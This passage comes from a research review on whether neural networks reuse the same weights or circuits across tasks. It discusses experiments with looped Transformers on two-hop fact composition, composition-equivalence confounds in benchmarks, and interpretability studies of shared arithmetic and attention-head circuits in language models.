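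Missing reuse remains a plausible cause of the failures on new combinations, but masks can only be used to describe a trained network. To test whether missing reuse causes the failures, researchers have to change the amount of reuse in a network while keeping its training data the same, and see whether the failures go away.

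## Tests of the explanation: forced weight sharing and wider training data

The most direct way to increase reuse is to build it into the network. A Transformer that runs the same layers twice can't keep separate copies of a function in its early and late layers. If missing reuse causes the failures on new combinations, such a network should succeed on combinations where an ordinary one trained on the same data fails. Researchers have also kept the network the same and changed only its training data. If the explanation is right, this should help less than sharing layers.

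### Facts that a network has to store twice

Two-hop reasoning suits this test because it needs the same function, looking up a fact, at two depths. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer Transformer on an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training set contained all 40,000 facts individually, plus two-hop questions such as where Anna's mother lives. These questions drew on only 95% of the facts, the *combined* facts. The network learned the other 5%, the *isolated* facts, only individually.

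The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions that combined facts. Accuracy on these questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a delay known as grokking. Accuracy on questions made up of isolated facts was zero even after 2 million steps, and neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind improved it.

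To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced the network's activity at one point with the activity from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. They found the division of labour described earlier, in which the lower layers find the intermediate entity (Anna's mother, Berta) and the upper layers look up the second fact (Berta lives in Bern). Two-hop training puts a second copy of combined facts, but not of isolated facts, in the upper layers. With isolated facts, the network still found the intermediate entity and failed only at the second lookup.

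Storing the facts twice still takes less space than memorizing the answers. At 7.2 two-hop training questions per combined fact, there are 273,600 questions, so a network that memorized everything would have to store 313,600 items, compared with 80,000 for two full copies of the facts. Wang and colleagues think this difference drives grokking, since weight decay favours the solution that stores less. One copy would take even less space, but a network with separate layers can't use it at both depths.

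The same kind of network did better at comparisons, such as which of two people is older. The two ages can be looked up independently, so the network does both lookups in the same lower layers, at different positions in the text and therefore with the same weights. After grokking, it also made correct comparisons with isolated facts, which were 10% of the total in this experiment. The network generalized only on the task where one copy of each fact was enough for both lookups, which fits the reuse explanation well, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

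### Running the same layers twice

In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four. The network then began to answer two-hop questions about isolated facts, though it learned to answer them much more slowly than new questions about combined facts.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this more thoroughly with looped Transformers, which pass their activity through the same stack of layers several times. The experiments used a four-layer stack and a world of the same size. With one pass, accuracy on isolated facts stayed at zero. With two passes, the network learned to combine them after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer Transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers, never learned to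 combine them.

The single-pass control has as many weights as the looped network but does less computation, and the eight-layer control does as much computation but has more weights. Both failed, so neither the smaller number of weights nor the extra computation explains the looped network's success.

Zhang and colleagues, whose shared-weight network was discussed earlier, also tried a more modern design modelled on Llama and natural-language facts from Wikidata. Without weight sharing, accuracy stayed near chance whenever the second fact was isolated. The table gives accuracy with sharing, in percent.

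| Design and data | Only first fact isolated | Only second fact isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, symbols | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama style, symbols | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 style, natural language | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama style, natural language | 98 | 74 | 62 |

This is the best evidence that missing reuse can cause a failure to generalize. But Zhang and colleagues' extra training of the upper layers also helped, so weight sharing is not the only remedy. Separate copies at the two depths work if both contain the fact. Sharing helps because one training example then updates the weights used at both depths.

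A network that can repeat one lookup should also handle longer chains, and Kohli and colleagues found that it does. In a smaller world, they trained networks on two-hop questions and added longer chains each time accuracy reached 95%. A network with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 facts. It struggled with chains longer than those in its training unless it was given extra passes at test time. Extra passes let it answer questions with up to 24 facts, but too many made its answers worse.

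A network trained with a varying number of passes took more than 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four facts, but needed few further steps to reach chains of 19. This also suggests that it learned a general procedure.

### When shared weights cannot read their input

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, made the test harder by using two separate worlds of 500 entities each, with the same kinds of relation in both. The network learned the individual facts of both worlds but saw two-hop questions about only one. In the earlier experiments, an entity with an isolated fact usually also had many combined facts, so the network had practice using that entity as an intermediate step. In this test, it had no such practice with any entity in the second world.

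A looped Transformer with two passes answered 71.1% of new questions about the first world but only 8.3% of those about the second. Yet when applied to the network's activity after the first pass, the output layer gave the correct intermediate entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds. The problem was that this activity differed from the entity's normal input encoding, with a cosine similarity of only 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second.

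Fu and colleagues then corrected the activity between the two passes, without any further training:

new activity = (1 − α) × old activity + α × input encoding of the most likely entity

Accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and accuracy on both worlds approached 100% with α around 0.5. The shared weights could already do the second lookup but had received the entity in a form they could not use. The failures on CTL++ suggested the same problem, but here the researchers repaired the encoding and the errors went away.

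Fu and colleagues built on this result with DiscoLoop, a network that makes a similar correction at every position and learns to use it during training. It reached almost 100% in both worlds. An ordinary Transformer with twice as many layers, all with separate weights, stayed below 20% in the first world and near zero in the second. The benefit was much smaller in a language model with 440 million parameters, where DiscoLoop raised the average score on seven standard benchmarks to 50.5, from 49.3 with plain looping.

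Looping also doesn't prevent memorization. Early in training, both looped networks could answer the two-hop training questions after one pass, so they had stored the answers. They lost this ability as they began to generalize, and DiscoLoop lost it sooner and more completely.

### Modules that are there from the start

Another way to impose structure is to give a network separate modules. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules and a signal indicating which rule applied. Networks whose modules were assigned to the rules by hand performed best in 61.4% of the experiments. Networks that learned the assignment from their whole input performed best in 7.3%, behind undivided networks at 10.8%. Networks that learned it from the rule signal alone performed best in the other 20.5%.

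The learned assignments often left some modules unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Modules therefore help if they specialize, but training often fails to make them specialize. The theoretical analysis in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* likewise finds that specialization is difficult, even for simple linear modules. However, Mittal and colleagues tested generalization on larger inputs or longer sequences, not on new combinations of rules.

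Built-in modules can also generalize without reuse. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network that processes two inputs in separate blocks and then combines the results. When the network learned a bell-shaped function of both inputs, each block separately learned much the same quadratic function of its own input, and the network generalized far outside its training data. Keeping the inputs apart was enough for this generalization because each block had the training it needed.

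### Changing only the data

If two-hop reasoning fails because of the form of the intermediate entity, better training data might also fix it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* tested this by adding examples in which the network only has to repeat an entity, such as answering "Berta" when given "Berta". These examples link the entity as an answer to the same entity as an input. In the simplest version of the task, ordinary Transformers of several designs then answered almost all two-hop questions correctly, although their training data contained none.

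The networks seem to have found a shortcut, so this result is less of a success for data alone than it looks. A single-layer model that only adds up the contributions of the words in the question could do the same. Training had made the weights for "Anna" resemble those for "Berta", so "Anna" pushed the output towards "Bern" directly, with no second lookup. Accuracy fell as the number of possible first relations grew from one to nine. If Anna has a mother, a teacher and seven other contacts in different towns, a direct link from Anna to one town no longer works.

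*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that two-hop reasoning in a simplified model is impossible without such repetition examples, because the encodings of "Anna" and "Berta" stay nearly at right angles. The training data can therefore determine whether representations become compatible. But a correct answer to a new question does not show that the network composed two lookups, let alone reused one.

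### Different instructions, same function

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar confusion affects many tests of new combinations. The networks receive the names of several functions and then six letters, and must apply each function in turn to the letters. *Direct* models learn to give only the final result, while *step-by-step* models also write out the result of each function. The test sequences combine the same functions in ways that did not occur in training.

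Two sequences of functions, F and F′, are composition equivalent on a set of inputs if F(x) = F′(x) for every input x in the set. For example, let "sort" put letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keep only the vowels, and "mode" return the most frequent letter. For the input "banana", filter gives "aaa" and mode turns that into "a". In the reverse order, mode gives "a" and filter leaves it unchanged. Sorting at any point makes no difference, so all six orders of the three functions give "a".

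With "pepper", the order of "filter" and "mode" matters. Applying "filter" first gives "e", but applying "mode" first gives nothing, because "mode" returns "p" and "filter" deletes it. The position of "sort" still makes no difference. A direct model can therefore treat "sort, filter, mode" as one function that returns the most frequent vowel. If the test then uses "filter, sort, mode", the names are in a new order, but the same function gives the correct answer.

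To remove such equivalences, Pruthi and colleagues used six random substitution tables, each of which replaces every letter with another. Different sequences of these tables almost always produce different functions. Direct models got 0% of the new sequences right at every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. They then padded the sequences with a function that leaves its input unchanged. This created equivalent sequences, since the padding can go anywhere, and the direct models became nearly perfect too.

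Pruthi and colleagues found the same effect with sequences of six functions from a set that included sort, filter and mode. Direct models got 4% right when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and 70% when all of them did. Two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same result on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs. When the threshold was 95%, accuracy was 84% even on the split meant to have no equivalents in training, because many weaker equivalences remained.

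The strict split removes whole families of similar sequences, so it may also change which functions the network is trained on in which positions. The random tables are less prone to this problem, but they are a very hard test because a direct model trained on pairs of tables is never given the result of either table by itself.

The SCAN errors described earlier involved plain "turn left" and "turn left thrice" but never "turn left twice". Equivalence between commands may explain this pattern. "Turn left twice" produces the same two actions as "turn opposite left", which is in the training data, while the only training command that produces exactly one or three left turns and nothing else is "turn left" itself. The high accuracy on the "turn left" split may therefore be partly due to test commands whose action sequences the network had already learned from other commands.

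Pruthi and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model, on predicting the output of short programs. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several programs for each problem. Fine-tuning on some of a problem's programs substantially improved accuracy on the others, but accuracy improved little on problems left out of fine-tuning. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. Programs for the same problem can have more in common than their results, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the pattern.

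The success of the step-by-step models fits the reuse explanation. An ordinary Transformer that gives only the final answer has to apply successive functions in different layers, with different weights. If it writes out each result, it can apply every function with the same weights and read each intermediate result in the normal input encoding. Writing out the steps provides both the shared weights of a looped Transformer and the correction that Fu and colleagues had to add. But step-by-step models also train on every intermediate result, so their training data differs as well.

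### How much of the task the training data cover

Pruthi and colleagues' other factor is module coverage, which is how well training represents the positions and neighbours that each function has in the test. For each position in the sequence, they compare the two distributions of functions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(test) × ln(p(test) / p(training))

The sum runs over the functions, and the final measure averages D over the positions. Suppose "sort" comes first in 50% of test sequences but only 10% of training sequences, while the other functions keep their relative shares. Then D for that position is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. D is zero if the shares match and infinite if "sort" never came first in training. A second measure compares pairs of neighbouring functions in the same way.

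Accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models as the difference in positions grew. Equivalences made the decline steeper, probably because they encourage shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar positions. Step-by-step models declined even though they apply the same weights at each step, so reusing weights does not remove the need for training data that covers those positions.

Coverage also describes the two-hop failures well. Ye and colleagues found that models answered three-fact questions correctly only if every fact after the first had appeared in combinations during training.

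*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in language models that write out their reasoning. The paper distinguishes skills, such as reversing a string, from routing, meaning the choice of which earlier result the next step uses. The researchers first trained models on worked examples that combined several steps, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This made the models as accurate on single operations as direct training on those operations did, and also helped with new combinations.

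When Kong and colleagues withheld an operation from the reinforcement learning, examples that combined it with other operations repaired its use in combinations, but examples of the operation alone did not. The separate layers of a Transformer can't fully explain this, because a model that writes out its steps can use the same weights each time. The model may also have to learn when to use the operation and what inputs to give it. However, Kong and colleagues' modules are patterns in written reasoning, so the model may use different weights each time a module recurs in the text.

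In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover the modules behind a set of tasks, up to a linear transformation, without training on an exponential number of combinations. One such condition, connected support, roughly requires that the modules not split into groups that never occur together in training. The two groups of functions in CTL++ were separated in this way.

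Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that ordinary networks can generalize to new combinations if they are large enough and have enough training data that sufficiently cover the space of tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two-hop training never covered the isolated facts, and accuracy on those facts stayed at zero even with a larger model or more data.

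*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) draws the same distinction for images, finding that training on more combinations of concepts improved compositional generalization but more data alone did not. The wider coverage also pushed the models toward encoding each image as a sum of separate parts, one for each concept.

### Better scores without a measure of reuse

Older results on language tasks were mixed. *-CFQ* (2020), a study of questions to a database, found that more training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but that new combinations remained difficult at every training set size tested. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), a 2022 study of pretrained language models found that after fine-tuning, larger models did no better on new combinations, or even did worse. Larger models did improve when they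 learned from examples in the prompt, but they were still less accurate than smaller fine-tuned models.

We can infer little about the best models of 2026 from these results or from Lake and Baroni's low scores on SCAN, which came from small recurrent networks trained only on SCAN. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because SCAN has been public since 2017 and, as Pruthi and colleagues point out, it is difficult to tell whether a test combination was new to a pretrained model.

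No study appears to have checked whether reuse rises along with scores on SCAN or similar benchmarks. The closest evidence from the scaling experiments is Redhardt and colleagues' finding that a linear readout can recover the parts of the task from the hidden activity of networks that generalize. This shows that the network represents the parts separately, but not whether it processes them with the same weights each time. A large network could also succeed with many copies of a function if its training data covered the cases each copy handles.

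### Missing reuse or missing coverage?

The two explanations overlap, because duplication increases the coverage a network needs. A looped Transformer can learn a fact from a single-fact question and use it at any depth if the encodings match, while an ordinary one needs training on the fact at each depth. For chains of ten facts, an ordinary network might need training on each of 40,000 facts at ten depths, or 400,000 cases in total.

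If the training data covered all these cases, the extra copies would require more examples and weights but would not reduce accuracy. The benefit of wider data is therefore consistent with the reuse explanation. The results from looped networks also do not refute the coverage explanation, since Fu and colleagues' looped Transformer failed on the world whose entities had never served as intermediate steps.

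The case that missing reuse explains the failures is strong for two-hop reasoning. Sharing weights turned near-total failure into substantial success on the same data, while the control models for computation and number of weights still failed. The case is much weaker for SCAN. The LSTMs that failed on "jump twice" already used the same weights for every word, and training on a few more commands with "jump" improved them greatly. Coverage predicts that improvement but doesn't explain why training on "jump" and "walk twice" isn't enough for "jump twice". Explaining that still requires knowing how the network encodes "jump" and which weights process it.

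To separate the two factors, researchers could train ordinary and looped Transformers on the same world while raising the share of facts that appear in two-hop questions from 5% to 95%. If missing reuse is the main problem, the looped networks should do well on isolated facts even when that share is small, while the ordinary ones should fail on them at every share. If the looped networks also need a large share, the limiting factor is more likely to be how training shapes the encodings.

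## Shared circuits in large language models

A looped Transformer shares weights by design. Ordinary language models have separate weights in every layer, so researchers have to look inside the trained model to find out whether it reuses anything. Most compare units rather than individual weights. Each Transformer layer contains attention heads, which each move information between positions in their own way, and a block of neurons that processes each position separately. A circuit is a set of these heads, blocks, neurons or connections that researchers have found to be causally responsible for a behaviour.

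Shared units are weaker evidence of reuse than shared weights. Every weight in a block of neurons leads into or out of exactly one neuron, so two tasks that depend on different neurons also depend on different weights in that block. But two tasks that depend on the same neuron may reach it through different weights, as in the earlier example of a unit that is little more than a wire.

### Estimating the effect of every neuron

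Activation patching copies activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Wang and colleagues used it to locate the two lookups in two-hop reasoning. Measuring every neuron's effect this way takes a separate run for each of the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a language model.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

score = (activity on prompt 1 − activity on prompt 2) × slope of M

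M measures how strongly the model prefers the first prompt's answer, scaled to equal 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. The slope is the gradient of M with respect to the neuron's activity on the second prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on "44 + 22 =" and 1 on "44 − 22 =", and the slope is 0.01. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.01 = 0.02, so copying its activity from the first prompt into the second should move the model's preference about 2% of the way from the second answer to the first. The calculation takes two runs and one gradient computation, but it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activity.

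### The same sums in numerals and in words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey et al., 2026) makes the most direct comparison between shared circuits and generalization. It tested 13 language models on the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They were base models, trained only to continue text, and they saw one solved example and had to answer immediately, so their scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of 2026 can do.

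The second prompt for each problem was the same problem with every plus and minus sign swapped. The researchers scored the neurons at the last position before the answer, averaged the scores over all problems in a format, and took the top 1% of neurons as that format's circuit. They measured the model's preference between its own answers to the two prompts, whether or not these were correct. Using the correct answers would have selected neurons that could produce them, even if the model did not rely on those neurons.

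| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Overlap with the numeral circuit (IoU) | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4 | – | – |
| English | 36.4 | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Since the circuits are equal in size, an IoU of 0.145 means that the English and numeral circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. The Spanish and Italian circuits share about 14% and 13% of their neurons with the numeral circuit. Two random selections of 1% of the model's neurons would have only 1% of their neurons in common, which gives an IoU of 0.005. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but most neurons in each word circuit are not in the numeral circuit.

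De Varda and colleagues also predicted which individual problems a model would solve. For each problem written in words, they summed the scores of the neurons in the numeral circuit and called this sum the loading. The models solved problems with a higher loading more often. The correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively.

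The models almost always failed when the loading was low. They succeeded more often when it was high, but the outcome was less certain. This makes sense if the numeral circuit handles only part of the task. A model also has to turn "forty-four" into a value the circuit can use and then express the result in the right words, and it can fail at either step.

Part of the asymmetry comes from the low accuracy. If a model gets only 7% of the Italian problems right, someone who always predicts failure is right 93% of the time without looking at any circuit.

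### What the correlation leaves open

The scores are estimates, so de Varda and colleagues checked them by activation patching. They ran each model on the version with swapped signs and copied in the numeral circuit's activity from the original problem. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the further this moved the model back toward its original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was much stronger than for random neurons. The circuit therefore influences the answers, but the experiment does not test whether engaging it more would correct a wrong answer.

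Low overlap could also occur because the model gets problems wrong. The circuits come from the model's own answers, and a model that cannot do a sum in Italian may do something else, such as repeat one of the numbers, which would involve other neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for numeral problems that the model got wrong barely predicted accuracy on problems written in words, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. The circuit for problems it got right had correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, but it was also based on four times as many problems.

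Training data could affect both overlap and accuracy. A model that has read many sums in English words may have learned to solve them and, separately, to encode "forty-four" like "44". The link between overlap and accuracy would then reflect training coverage as much as reuse. Larger models might also have both more overlap and higher accuracy, and these influences are difficult to separate with only 13 models, several from the same family.

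The model's uncertainty about its next word sometimes predicts success better than loading does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two explained about the same share of the variance in correctness for English (11.9% for uncertainty and 11.0% for loading), but uncertainty explained much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Still, loading did at least as well as classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's activity, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

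### Repairing one format with another

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Removing these shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

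The researchers then took calculations that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats mostly share one circuit, and that failures arise when its neurons are in the wrong state.

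Some of this success may have a simpler explanation. The researchers copied neurons from layer 16 onward in Llama-3-8B, and by layer 19 a linear readout can recover the answer from the model's activity in more than half of cases. The copied neurons may therefore have already contained the finished answer. In that case, the repair would be good evidence of compatible representations, because the model could use the answer whichever format produced it, but it would not show where the failed calculation went wrong.

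The shared neurons also do not always have the same role. Earlier work had found that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb. One neuron might respond to results in a certain range, and another to results that leave a certain remainder after division. Naganna and colleagues assigned each shared neuron to one or more families of these rules. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons got exactly the same assignment in all three formats, although the assignments overlapped substantially (a three-way IoU of 0.64).

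### Same input, different task

None of this shows whether the overlap is specific to arithmetic. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) included other tasks for comparison. Its circuits are sets of connections between heads and blocks of neurons, found with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. In some tasks, the model had to give the value of an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3, in numerals or in words. In another, it only had to spell the expression out.

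Overlap between circuits was generally low, but it was relatively high between the circuits for calculating in numerals and for calculating in words. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out did not show this higher overlap, even though the input was the same. The circuits for arithmetic and for grammar were largely separate.

In Csordás and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, the weights used depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the function being computed. This difference may arise because a language model, unlike the double-addition network, receives all its input through the same layer and is trained on text where "two" and "2" appear in many similar contexts. It therefore has more opportunity to convert them to a common form before calculating.

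Kisako and colleagues also warn that circuits with low overlap may not be independent, because several tasks can depend heavily on the same few connections. They therefore tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions could calculate them reasonably well when the researchers kept a fixed 2.5% of all connections. They suspect that, because its size was fixed, the circuit included connections that spelling does not need.

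### Heads that serve two tasks

The best-known case of reuse between different tasks comes from an older study of GPT-2 Medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). In the first of its two tasks, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to continue with "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list of three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one.

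In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word from the text into the answer. The heads in between differ. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, a different group directs the copying heads to the object the question is about. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) were common to both.

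GPT-2 Medium always scored the right name above the wrong one in the name task, but it got only 49.6% of the colours right in the colour task. Its inhibition heads were active in the colour task but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: three of the inhibition heads and one that lowers the score of any word it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7% with no new mistakes. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from their role in the name task.

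This result shows that the copying heads respond to the same signal in both tasks. It does not show that the model could almost solve the task by itself, because the researchers had to specify for the heads which colours were wrong. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model identifies the object too late for its inhibition heads to use that information, and suggest that a recurrent model could use these heads on a second pass. A looped Transformer offers a similar remedy when a fact is available only at the wrong depth.

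Among the circuits for string operations, merging those for "swap" and "reverse" gave only 33% accuracy on "shift", a worse result than the merger that performed "echo". More overlap between circuits also did not always mean better performance. Mondorf and colleagues found high overlap between the two circuits for joining a pair of strings, one for each order, but the network performed worst on these two operations.

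Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found attention heads that matter for both artificial and natural text. They varied the numbers of two symbols in otherwise fixed prompts and picked eight heads in Pythia-410M that transmitted the effect of these counts to the model's choice between "yes" and "no". In the natural-text task, the model judged which of two claims more reports supported. Removing the eight heads lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The eight heads might weigh evidence in both settings, or they might affect almost any choice between "yes" and "no".

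### Reused features

Anthropic's researchers study smaller and more interpretable pieces than attention heads. They train a replacement for a model's blocks of neurons, made of features that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognizable concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses features for addition in quite different contexts. A review of the paper describes one feature that responds to a number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The reused part is therefore an entry in an addition table rather than a general adder.

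In an example of two-hop reasoning from the same study, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, it answered "Sacramento". The second step could therefore use a state from a different prompt. The model also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

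Claude 3.5 Haiku also shares features between languages, and according to Anthropic, the shared proportion is more than twice as high as in a smaller model. These findings are hard to generalize, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose to present successful cases. The replacement model also only approximates the original.

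### Programs in several languages

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) looked for reuse in models that write code. The models read a description of a program followed by a fixed closing passage. The researchers then blocked access to the description, so the models had to write the program from what they had stored at the closing passage. The best coders among 26 models could still do this fairly well.

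If the stored state is roughly a sum of separate parts for the function and the programming language, it should be possible to change one part and leave the other alone. Suppose the task is to add the digits of a number in Java, and the researchers want a program that multiplies them. They can calculate

edit = average over other languages of (state for multiplying − state for adding)

and add this edit to the state for the Java task. In three Transformers and one recurrent model, such edits generally worked nearly as well as edits calculated from the target language itself. Starting from a prompt that specified neither function nor language, the researchers could also supply both by adding two separate edits. Adding a third for the choice between recursion and iteration was much harder.

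The separation is imperfect, since an edit for iteration taken from Haskell gave a Java program a Haskell-like style. The main tests covered only four functions, which Christensen and colleagues chose because the models could program them without access to the description. The descriptions had the same wording in every language, which probably helped. A shared direction of activity implies even less about shared weights than a shared neuron does, because later layers could process it with different weights for each language.

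In a more practical test, Christensen and colleagues fine-tuned models on an invented algorithm in Python alone, and the models could then write it in several other languages. Reuse should make such transfer possible, but the experiment did not check whether the amount of transfer depended on the amount of reuse.

A toy experiment in the same paper suggests that good performance does not guarantee a reusable state. Small Transformers learned sequences in which three functions recurred in eight artificial languages. Combined edits for function and language worked 99% of the time in a network that could look back only eight positions, but only 9% of the time in one that could look back over the whole sequence, although both predicted the sequences about equally well. The second network may have kept reusable information elsewhere, or reread the sequence when needed.

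### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Shared parts are evidence of a shared function only if unrelated tasks don't share them too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and the task with names. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

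They did this once with attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the parts, and once with individual neurons. They used both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different estimate of each part's influence. To measure whether a circuit is specific to its task, they removed it and recorded the loss of accuracy. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 40 points on average, the specificity gap is 20 points.

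| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (%) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were very similar across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred across examples of that task.

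Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies of reuse, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, did not establish whether tasks share parts because they use the same method or because every task needs those parts. The criticism is fair, but it applies less to heads than to blocks of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were blocks and only three were heads, and Merullo and colleagues counted only heads. They also note that GPT-2's circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with its circuit for names, so not every pair of tasks overlaps.

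Addition was an exception even at the level of whole heads and blocks. When Li and Subramani removed only the parts of the addition circuit that another task's circuit did not share, they eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Removing the exclusive parts of the other tasks' circuits did not have such a specific effect.

### Why the size of the parts matters

Suppose a block has 1,000 neurons, of which addition uses 100 and translation uses a different 100. The two tasks share the block, so removing it damages both, but they share no neurons, so each task survives the removal of the other's neurons. Whether the model reuses parts across the two tasks therefore depends on whether a part is a block or a neuron. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) observe in *Circuit Tracing* that large components have many unrelated roles.

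A neuron that helps only to add numbers ending in 6 and 9, in either order, is useful for 2 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. Li and Subramani would exclude it from the addition circuit because it appears in fewer than half of the examples, even if the model used it for every such sum in numerals, words and code. The low recurrence of neurons across examples therefore does not rule out reuse across formats. De Varda and colleagues average the scores over all problems, so they could keep such a neuron if its effect was large enough.

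Because of superposition, neurons may also be the wrong parts to compare. Features are meant to solve this problem, but Li and Subramani found that in Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

An overlap figure is informative only when compared with figures for parts of the same size. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between the neuron circuits of most pairs of tasks, apart from two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. An IoU of 0.145 between the neurons selected for sums in numerals and those selected for sums in English therefore probably reflects something about arithmetic, and not just neurons that every task needs. The comparison is loose because the two studies select their neurons differently.

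The choice of method also affects which circuits are found. For heads and blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an IoU of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from estimation error, and some may arise because several different circuits can explain the same behaviour, as they did in the tiny networks that computed XOR.
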